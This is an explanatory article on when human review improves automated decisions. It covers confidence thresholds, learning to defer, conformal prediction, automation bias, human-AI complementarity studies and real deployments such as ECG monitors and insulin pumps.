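The difference lay in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Sonnet 5 had stated higher confidence in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers required 81% reliability when setting the threshold, as a safety margin. With cases picked at random, people would have had to review just under half of them for either system. Using confidence to pick cases reduced that share by roughly 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 but only about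 8 for GPT-5.4.

Across the 16 systems, accuracy and the quality of this ranking were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12), so a buyer who compares accuracy scores learns almost nothing about how well a system's confidence will identify its errors.

The share of cases needing review depends on the available confidence thresholds as well as on how well a model ranks its answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, none of which worked as a threshold, so it met the target only when every case was reviewed. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target.

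Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would succeed 90% of the time, as no clinician reviewed any cases in the study. They report that this rate could fall to about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4 before a system no longer qualified. These percentages are for medical records and would be different for pumps, but the formula applies to any device that refers its doubtful cases to a person.

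### Learning when the person is likely to be right

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how well the person receiving a case would judge it. Suppose a pump model is 70% sure of its diagnosis when the problem looks like cavitation (vapour bubbles in the water) and 85% sure when it looks like a bearing fault. Technicians diagnose 60% of the cavitation cases and 97% of the bearing faults correctly. An 80% threshold would send them only the cavitation cases, even though they are less accurate than the model on those and more accurate on bearing faults.

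Learning to defer addresses this by training on the person's record as well as the machine's. It works in four steps:

1. Engineers collect past cases with the sensor data, the correct answer and the answer a person gave.
2. They add "defer" to the outputs the model can choose.
3. In training, the model incurs a penalty for its own error if it answers, and for the person's error, plus a fee for their time, if it defers.
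4. In use, the system defers when the person's estimated chance of being right, less the fee, is higher than the machine's.

In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed an early method for learning when to defer to an expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) found that a system trained this way could learn never to defer. The classifier's error on its training examples fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so handing over a case offered no benefit during training. Mozannar and Sontag, who wrote the 2020 paper, tested their own method on images in 100 categories, with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time in some categories and guessed in the others. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 of the categories, the method beat a confidence threshold by 1.6 percentage points on average. Otherwise it did about as well as the threshold.

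That is a modest gain for a method that needs many records of people's answers, which a plant may never have kept. Later work fits real workplaces better but needs even more data. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose both which expert gets a case and what information to give them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose reliability changes over time, as a technician's might during a night shift.

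The cost of deferring to a person also changes. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that the mathematical guarantees for these methods typically hold for one fixed cost. A plant that loses half its technicians may therefore have to retrain its deferral rule, whereas it could change a simple threshold in a minute.

Before sending an alert, a robot in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) estimated how much the particular operator's intervention would help. Its estimates averaged 0.63, against a measured value of 0.65, and it made more progress per alert than the alternative in the study. The participants, who were sorting objects at the same time, still found it hard to divide their attention.

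*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) shows how much accuracy a good choice between two sources could add, although both sources were machines. On faults in a simulated chemical plant, a specialist model was right 83.33% of the time and a group of large language models 64.67%. Always picking whichever was right would have given 92.76%. When the language models saw the specialist's diagnosis and made the final call, they reached only 77.43%, worse than the specialist alone. Their main error was keeping their own wrong answer, which they did in 140 of the 295 cases where the specialist could have corrected them. They gave up a right answer for the specialist's wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases. The language models had no training in when to defer, so the result is weak evidence about systems that have. But a plant can't assume that a capable model will sort cases well without such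 training.

### Asking when more than one answer is plausible

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. The user chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, and past cases determine how large the set has to be. Much of the method comes from a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer.

The robot planner KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built at Princeton and Google DeepMind, uses the set to decide when to ask for help. Someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The procedure is as follows:

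1. The researchers collect 400 example situations and label the right action in each, which takes between 1.5 and 4 hours.
2. For each example, they compute a score of 1 minus the confidence the language model gave to the right action. A high score means the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores and choose a cutoff q that most of them fall below. For 85% success, the basic formula takes the 341st lowest of the 400. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter version.
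4. In a new situation, the model proposes four actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a confidence. Every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q goes into the set.
5. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose q is 0.7, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.3 to be in the set. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both are in the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.1, the robot goes ahead without asking.

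In 50 trials of sorting toy food on a table, with a target success rate of 75%, a robot using KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help on 58% of the steps. A simpler method with the same planning success asked for help on 72% of the steps. Without help, the robot completed 38% of the tasks. In a kitchen task, KnowNo still met its target for correct plans when it used GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A conformal guarantee can therefore hold even with a bad model, because the system sends nearly every case to a person.

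The guarantee holds only for new situations of the same kind as the examples, and only if the person always answers correctly. It also depends on the robot perceiving the objects correctly and being able to carry out the plan. In the kitchen trials, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Researchers have since applied conformal sets to sensor data. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reports an average set size of 1.06 at 99% confidence for faults in railway track circuits, which detect trains. If every set held one or two faults, KnowNo's rule would send about 6% of the cases to an engineer. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) adapts the method to test whether a new reading fits normal operation.

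KnowNo chooses from a short list, but many machines move continuously and go wrong gradually. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) used a model that directly controls a robot arm to compare a conformal threshold on the model's uncertainty with a small classifier trained on steps that people had marked as needing help. The threshold called for help on 12% of steps in failed attempts and 3% in successful ones, while the classifier did so on 47% and 5%. The classifier could track how uncertainty changed within each step, which a single number hides, but people had to label the steps first.

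### Labels that retrain the detector

Active learning selects cases whose labels are expected to improve the detector. The detector scores a batch of readings, and software picks a few for review, often those closest to the alarm threshold, where a label is most likely to move the boundary between normal readings and faults. An operator labels each one as a fault or as harmless, engineers retrain the detector on those labels, and the cycle repeats. If an operator marks thirty alarms as ordinary start-up vibration, the retrained detector should stop raising alarms for it, and the next batch can cover other kinds of readings.

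The case that most needs review may not be the one whose label would most improve the detector. A pump with a 5% chance of a fault is well worth reviewing on the costs above, but if the plant has already labelled hundreds like it, one more label will improve the detector little. A plant that uses one queue for both purposes has to decide how to divide its operators' time between checking pumps for current faults and labelling cases to improve the detector.

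Retraining is a further obstacle, because it takes computing infrastructure and machine-learning skills that factories rarely have on site. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a detector for product-inspection cameras that avoids retraining. The detector keeps a memory bank of what normal products look like and flags whatever differs too much from it. When it makes a mistake, a quality engineer corrects the bank directly. This also suits new production lines, which have almost no data to train on. However, wrong corrections can take effect as quickly as right ones. If an engineer adds a real defect to the bank of normal examples, the detector becomes more likely to pass similar defects.

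If operators label only the cases the detector selects, faults it scores as normal never get a label. Retraining can then make the detector better at finding faults it already partly recognises, while it still misses the others.

### Errors that stay out of the queue

All these methods can miss an error that looks like a correct answer. If the detector gives a failing pump a fault probability of 0.1%, the pump falls below even the perfect reviewer's band, and nobody will look at it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied a different kind of system, teams of software agents. They used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence of the error before the failure, but something had flagged a problem in only 31%.

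A model's estimate of its own reliability can be wrong when a sensor is faulty. In the oilfield simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues' model correctly classified every stretch of data from a stuck sensor but only 48% of those from a drifting one, even where the drift was large enough to measure. A stuck sensor produces a flat line, which is easy to spot, but a reading that rises slowly resembles a real change in the well. The paper shows one drift that raised no alarm in 72 hours.

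The same software did worse when it was moved to a new simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. It labelled every alarm an attack, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its confidence scores were useless for choosing which cases to send to a person. Refitting its model of normal operation on 60 ordinary episodes from the new site largely solved the problem, but someone first had to notice that it needed refitting.

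*Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguity, where a case falls between known categories, from novelty, where it resembles little or nothing in the training data. A threshold on p is designed for ambiguity and can miss novel cases. Given a new kind of fault, a model may be uncertain which known category fits, but it may also confidently assign the fault to the wrong one.

Having several detectors vote is only a partial solution, since their agreement may only reflect a shared weakness. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026), most detectors found the obvious clusters of anomalies, but few found the isolated ones. Many also raised the same false alarms, two of which coincided with planned reactor shutdowns.

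### Calibration, novelty checks and random audits

The usual remedy for misplaced confidence is calibration, in which engineers adjust a model's scores to match the frequencies in past data. If a model is calibrated, about 5% of the pumps it gives a 5% chance of a fault are faulty. This matters for Chow's rule, because *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. But at Aljumaily and colleagues' three simulated sites, the adjustment reduced the calibration error at one and increased it at the other two.

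A model that gave every check at the hypothetical plant the base rate of one in 4,000 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between pumps. Rare faults also make calibration hard to verify at the 0.2% edge of the review band, where it matters most. A thousand pumps with that score would include only about two faults, too few to tell whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.4%.

To catch unfamiliar events, engineers can add a separate check that compares each new reading with the training data and sends unusual ones to a person, however confident the model is. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a conformal version for spotting rare or unknown faults in a space launcher, but warns that conformal guarantees hold only on average and that reliability can suffer when new data differ greatly from the calibration data. A novelty check will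 also flag harmless rare events, such as a planned shutdown, and can miss problems that look normal. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who kept the readings consistent with the physics of the site, their system raised an alarm in 45% of the attacks and identified 2% as attacks.

In a random audit, a person checks a sample of the cases that no rule selected for review, so the choice of cases doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own reliability. Random audits are an inefficient way to correct errors. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts data from reports of clinical trials, sends a person the items on which its AI agents disagree. That queue held 15.6% of the items and 40% of the errors, and reviewing it raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of items at random raised it to only 93.0%. However, people who reviewed only the queue would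 miss the other 60% of the errors.

Random audits are a much worse value when faults are rare. At the hypothetical plant, only about one unflagged check in 80,000 is a missed fault. At 20 per review, finding one would cost around 1.6 million and prevent a loss of 10,000.

An audit is more useful for testing whether the plant is right to leave those cases unreviewed. If an audit of 1,500 randomly chosen checks finds no missed faults, the plant can be 95% confident that the rate of missed faults is below about 0.2%. Below that rate, even a perfect review would cost more than it saves. The audit costs 30,000, but its result is an average and can hide a small group of pumps with a much higher rate. Suppose that 1% of the unflagged checks come from pumps with drifting sensors, and that 5% of those checks miss a fault. About 15 of the 1,500 audited checks would come from such pumps, and there is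 nearly a 50% chance that the audit would find no missed faults among them. The plant could sample more heavily from pumps whose sensors are overdue for calibration, but someone would first have to suspect the sensors.

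## Whether review improves decisions: the condition and the experiments

The third premise of the argument is that an operator who receives a doubtful case judges it better than the machine does. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who decide with an AI's help. Most compare these people with people who had no AI, which is the wrong comparison for a plant that could let the machine decide alone.

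### Better than the person, or better than the machine

Augmentation means that a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. Complementarity, the synergy described in the first section, means that they do better than either one alone. Suppose operators correctly diagnose 80% of faults on their own and 90% when they see a detector's answer, while the detector alone correctly diagnoses 95%. The detector improves the operators' accuracy by ten points, but the plant would do five points better using the detector alone.

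Augmentation is the right measure for a hospital whose doctors will read every scan anyway. A designer who could let the machine act without review needs the human and machine together to outperform the machine alone. If the machine is better than the human, this is the same as requiring complementarity.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, counted 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, and 76 of them reported positive outcomes. That is good evidence of augmentation, but it doesn't show that the people improved on the AI. Control-room research can have the same gap. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, many of them chemical engineering students, handled alarms at a simulated formaldehyde plant, and one of four groups had an AI decision aid. Because the AI never handled the alarms by itself,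 the study can test whether the aid helps operators but not whether they improve on its decisions.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Let a be the share of cases that the machine gets right. The reviewer corrects a share h of its errors, but also overturns a share f of its correct outputs. After review, the correct cases are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

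accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than a when (1 − a)h > af, which rearranges to

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side rises steeply as the machine improves. The last column of this table is for a reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors and overturns 3% of its correct outputs.

| Machine's accuracy | h/f needed | Accuracy after review (h = 50%, f = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
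| 70% | 2.3 | 82.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 92.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 94.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 96.5% |

This reviewer improves decisions only if the machine is right less than about 94.3% of the time. If a plant upgrades its detector from 90% to 99% accuracy and keeps the same review procedure, the reviewer will start making decisions worse, even though the reviewer is as good as before.

If a reviewer ignores the machine and is right with probability p, whatever the machine said, then h = p and f = 1 − p. The condition reduces to p > a, so the reviewer must be more accurate than the machine. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only by choosing well when to overrule the machine.

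The h/f a reviewer needs depends on the machine's accuracy on the cases the reviewer sees. At the hypothetical plant, the detector gets about 240 of its 48,000 daily checks wrong, nearly all of them false alarms. It is right 99.5% of the time, so someone who reviewed every check would need an h/f of about 199. The fallible reviewer from the previous section, who errs 10% of the time in both directions, has an h/f of 9 and would raise the number of daily errors from 240 to 4,800. If that person sees only the alarms, of which about 11 in 251 are real, the detector's accuracy on those cases is 4.5% and the h/f needed is 0.05, so the same reviewer would be very useful.

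The condition weights all errors equally. If a correction saves S on average and a spoiled output costs L, the requirement becomes h/f > a/(1 − a) × L/S, before the cost of the review. At the plant, wrongly clearing a real alarm costs 10,000 and cancelling a false one saves 500, so L/S is 20. This raises the required h/f from 0.05 to about 0.95, which the fallible reviewer still easily exceeds.

### What the experiments found on average

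*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early synthesis. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations.

The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

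One experiment in the synthesis used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. The h/f needed was 2.7 in both cases, so the difference in results came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

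In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like an operator approving a machine's proposal. The losses occurred in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most alarm handling requires. But results varied widely between experiments, and researchers chose the tasks, so the average poorly predicts the result at any one plant.

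Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that the average is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. They recoded all 74 papers behind the synthesis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When participants had both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, g was +0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. When they had explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31.

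No experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The idea is still plausible, and it points to a weakness in alarm review. A technician who opens a bearing sees at once whether the alarm was right, but may learn nothing for weeks after dismissing one.

Generative AI has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, almost none of which were in the first synthesis. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The comparison with the better of the two uses only 54 experiments, against 451 for the comparison with people, because few researchers had measured the AI by itself. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of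 the task, a pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test.

In one exception, reported in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. People answered 55.5% of the questions correctly on their own, and working with the model raised that by 24 percentage points on average. The researchers credit people who actively questioned the model and checked its answers for errors. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the same people would need a higher h/f to improve on a stronger model.

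### Circuit boards, heartbeats and endoscopy videos

The experiment closest to industrial review took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and about half also saw a heatmap marking where the AI detected a possible defect. The reported detection rates imply that the AI alone classified 195 of the 200 images correctly.

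Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, bring together seven clinical studies in which professionals gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. They prove that if the person always keeps an answer that the AI agrees with, the pair can be more accurate than the AI alone only when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. This restates the condition above. We can calculate h and f for each study from their published counts.

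| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | h | f | h/f | h/f needed | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, score only | not measured | 97.5% | 86% | 6.5% | 13 | 39 | 93.3% |
| Circuit boards, score and heatmap | not measured | 97.5% | 97% | 1.4% | 69 | 39 | 98.6% |
| Heartbeat recordings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77% |
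| Bleeding risk, endoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 78% |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy video | 77% | 73% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80% |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 88% |

The clinicians improved on the AI in three of the seven studies, the same three in which they were more accurate than the AI to begin with. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, including one of those three.

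At Siemens, workers who saw only the score caught 86% of the AI's errors but still made the results worse, because they also overruled 6.5% of its correct verdicts. Workers who saw the heatmap overruled only 1.4% of correct verdicts, and both groups took about five seconds per board. This is the best evidence here that a reviewer can improve on a machine that is already right 97.5% of the time, but it is thin because the AI made only five errors, and each group's h is an average over those five boards.

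The improvement came from scrapping fewer good boards. Workers with heatmaps found 93.0% of the defective boards, almost the same as the 92.9% that the AI found alone. They corrected nearly all of the AI's errors, so they must have let through about two defects that it had flagged while catching the two it had missed.

In a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists, by contrast, human review lowered overall accuracy. The AI alone was right on about 90% of chest X-rays, while radiologists with heatmaps were right on about 79%. But the radiologists found 90.4% of the images with lung lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone, so a hospital that considers a missed lesion much worse than an unnecessary scan would still want their review.

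### Automation bias

Reviewers can fail by missing the machine's errors (a low h) or by changing its correct outputs (a high f). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, causes reviewers to miss errors.

In an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with valves, flow meters and tanks, a task much like plant monitoring. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, and the students could open the underlying readings to check it. The researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect. It gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

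Of the 42 students with a diagnostic aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Five had checked everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis, and four of those could not report the readings correctly. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An audit log that records which screens an operator opened would not reveal this failure.

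Even so, the students did better than the aid alone. They accepted nearly all of its correct diagnoses, so f was close to zero, and they caught 57% of the wrong ones. Over those 19 faults, that makes about 98% correct, compared with 95% for the aid. Automation bias makes reviewers miss errors they could have caught, but a reviewer who never overrules the machine leaves its accuracy unchanged. The losses in the syntheses come from reviewers overruling the machine when it was right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports the same kind of loss in baggage screening, and suggests that people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it and underestimate how good the machine is.

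Experience partly protects people from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations changed how much evidence people required before deciding, and that experts were as susceptible as novices, although the experts were better at telling the cases apart.

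### What has been tried against it

Explanations are the most common remedy, but their record is mixed. The 2024 synthesis found no significant difference between systems with and without them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. That would explain the two heatmap results. A worker can look at the marked spot on a circuit board and see whether a component is missing, but a radiologist still needs full judgement to assess a marked shadow on a lung. The heatmaps made radiologists less likely to overrule the AI when it was right, but radiologists who had them corrected only 51% of its errors, compared with 58% for those without.

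The effort of correcting an error matters as well as the effort of checking for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra work. If a reviewer can dismiss an alarm with one click but must fill in a form to dispute it, the form will lower h.

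Displaying the AI's confidence also made no significant difference on average in the 2024 synthesis. As with the thresholds in the previous section, much may depend on how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AIs that were each right 66% of the time but whose confidence figures differed in how well they made this separation. The person and AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone more often when the separation was better.

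Another approach is to make the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. According to *AI Watchdog*, such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do, but three of them failed in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective measures frustrating.

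Judging first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. All seven clinical studies in the table used this order. In the ECG study, clinicians who were right switched to the AI's wrong answer in only 12 of 83 cases. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer in 102 of 173. None of the seven studies had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so the order may not be the cause.

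The cheapest remedy with good evidence on a monitoring task is to let operators see the machine fail. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the diagnostic aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it failed again later, 2 of those 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. A plant could include a few false diagnoses in operators' training. The longest sessions lasted only two hours, so the experiment doesn't show how often a plant would have to repeat this training.

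### Knowledge that the sensors lack

In most of these experiments, the reviewer gets the same image or reading as the machine. An experienced technician could object that this leaves out the main reason for having a person there, which is to use information the machine lacks. At a plant, the technician may know that contractors are working on the pipework, or may smell hot oil that no sensor can detect.

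The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time and a technician overrules it only on the basis of outside knowledge, correcting 20% of its errors and spoiling 0.1% of its correct outputs. Then h/f is 200, and accuracy rises to 99.1%. The reviewer in the first table corrected far more of the same machine's errors but judged every case afresh, which lowered accuracy to 96.5%.

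The spinal X-ray study shows how much a reviewer can help when their errors are unrelated to the AI's. The orthopaedists and the AI were about equally accurate, at 79% and 78%, but both were wrong on only 4.9% of the cases, about what would be expected by chance. Together they reached 88%. In the ECG study, both were wrong on 20% of the cases, compared with 12% expected by chance, and the clinicians made the AI's results worse. A reviewer who has information the AI lacks should share fewer of its errors. The X-ray study doesn't test this, because its orthopaedists had no such information, and it used only 12 images.

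Expertise is easier to test than outside knowledge, but the results are mixed. The 2024 synthesis found no significant difference between types of participant, while the 2026 one found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people. In the circuit-board task, the heatmap improved factory workers' balanced accuracy, which gives good and defective boards equal weight, by 7.7 percentage points. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, the improvement was 6.3 points.

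The most direct evidence counts against the objection, because it shows that reviewers can have outside knowledge and fail to act on it. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. The pilots could feel how the aircraft was behaving, but when the aid was wrong, they tended to follow it despite what they felt, and did worse than pilots with no aid.

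The pilots had seconds to decide. A technician with an hour to walk over to the pump might do better, so the experiments don't settle the objection for slower work. A plant can test it by having operators record, with each override, any information they had that the detector lacked, and later checking whether overrides based on such information were right more often than the others.

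## What happened when people reviewed real devices

In the experiments, researchers knew the right answers and made sure that the reviewer's decision took effect. With most working devices, people may never learn whether a dismissed alarm was real, and a reviewer's decision has to pass through an organisation before it changes anything. Five deployments show how people perform under these conditions: wearable heart monitors, insulin pumps, gunshot sensors, school cameras and robotaxis. The evidence ranges from a study of 14,606 patients to a single false alarm at one school.

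### Heart monitors

A wearable ECG monitor records the heart's electrical activity for days or weeks, far more than a doctor can read. Usually, software marks possible abnormal rhythms, a certified technician checks the recording, and a doctor receives a report. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could report to the doctor without the technician. The study, DRAI MARTINI, used recordings of US patients who wore a monitor for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019.

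The 167 technicians had analysed these recordings as part of their ordinary paid work. They reviewed each one in full and verified every event that an older algorithm had detected. The researchers later ran a newer model, DeepRhythmAI, on the same raw signals. They selected 5,235 strips of 34 seconds, mainly from episodes that the AI, the technicians or both had marked as abnormal. Panels of three experts, nearly all cardiologists, decided what each strip showed without knowing why it was in the sample.

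The main results concern five critical arrhythmias. A miss means that every episode of that arrhythmia in a patient's recording went unnoticed.

| Arrhythmia | Found by AI | Found by technicians | AI findings that were real | Technician findings that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Other fast rhythm from the upper heart, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
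| Fast rhythm from the lower heart, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete block between upper and lower heart | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| All five | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The AI missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians, about 14 times as many. Yet the technicians were slightly more accurate overall, at 98.4% against 98.1%, so a hospital that chose by accuracy alone would keep using them. Most patients have none of these arrhythmias, so a small rise in the false positive rate can lower overall accuracy even when far fewer arrhythmias are missed.

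The AI produced 12 false positives per 1,000 days of recording, compared with 5 for the technicians. That is one in every six recordings instead of one in every fourteen. These figures exclude cases where one critical arrhythmia was mistaken for another. On the same basis, the AI had 2.3 misses per 1,000 patients, compared with 39.4 for the technicians. The AI therefore produces a little under three extra false findings for each additional patient whose arrhythmia it catches.

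Physicians would still have to deal with those false findings, because the proposed arrangement has them confirm the episodes the AI selects instead of searching the recording. No health professional sees most of the recording, so the AI's misses go uncorrected. Nearly three in four findings of fast rhythms from the lower heart were false. Even a mediocre reviewer would help with these, since the h/f needed is only about 0.4 if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

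The study did not measure how well busy doctors would review the findings. The panels worked under research conditions, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that panel members may have been more or less careful than they would be with their own patients. But even if doctors accepted every real finding from a technician, the AI arrangement would still catch more arrhythmias unless they rejected about 19% or more of the AI's real findings.

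The larger gap in the evidence is that the technicians worked with a different algorithm, so the study compares an older algorithm plus people with a newer one alone. It gives no h or f for technicians reviewing DeepRhythmAI's output, which they might have improved. Johnson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the older software and suspect that time pressure and information overload explain some of the rest. The technicians' risk of a miss was 7.8 times the AI's in recordings of one or two days and 17.9 times in recordings of eight days or more. This fits that suspicion, although nobody measured workload.

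The AI and the technicians may have missed some of the same arrhythmias, so both may have missed more than the figures show. The study also did not follow the patients' health afterwards. Medicalgorithmics, which makes the monitor and the AI, supplied the technology, data curation and statistical analysis. It also pays consulting fees to the lead researcher, who designed the study before receiving them. None of its employees sat on the steering committee. These concerns could not easily account for such a large difference in misses, but an independent repeat with another device would be useful.

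### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to take it. An automated insulin delivery system combines a sensor under the skin that reports glucose every few minutes, an algorithm that calculates the dose, and a pump that delivers it. In a hybrid system, the user announces each meal, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate, and the algorithm handles the dosing. A fully automatic system gets no announcement and reacts when the glucose reading rises.

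These systems can test the objection at the end of the previous section, that a person may know something the sensors do not detect. The user knows about a meal before eating it, but the sensor registers it only after glucose has begun to rise. Insulin delivered under the skin then takes roughly an hour to reach its strongest effect, so a dose triggered by the sensor acts late.

Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day that a person's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) gave a hybrid system to two thirds of 168 participants. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% in that group and stayed at 59% in the group that used a sensor and an ordinary pump. Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues (2023) tested a fully automatic system on 26 adults with type 1 diabetes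 and poor glucose control. The participants' time in range was 50% with that system and 36% with an ordinary pump and a sensor.

The people in the fully automatic trial had much worse control to begin with, so the 21-percentage-point gap between the two trials (71% versus 50%) does not measure the benefit of announcing meals. Compared with an ordinary pump, the fully automatic system improved control by about 14 points and the hybrid by about 11. This does not show that the automatic system is better, because people who start lower have more to gain.

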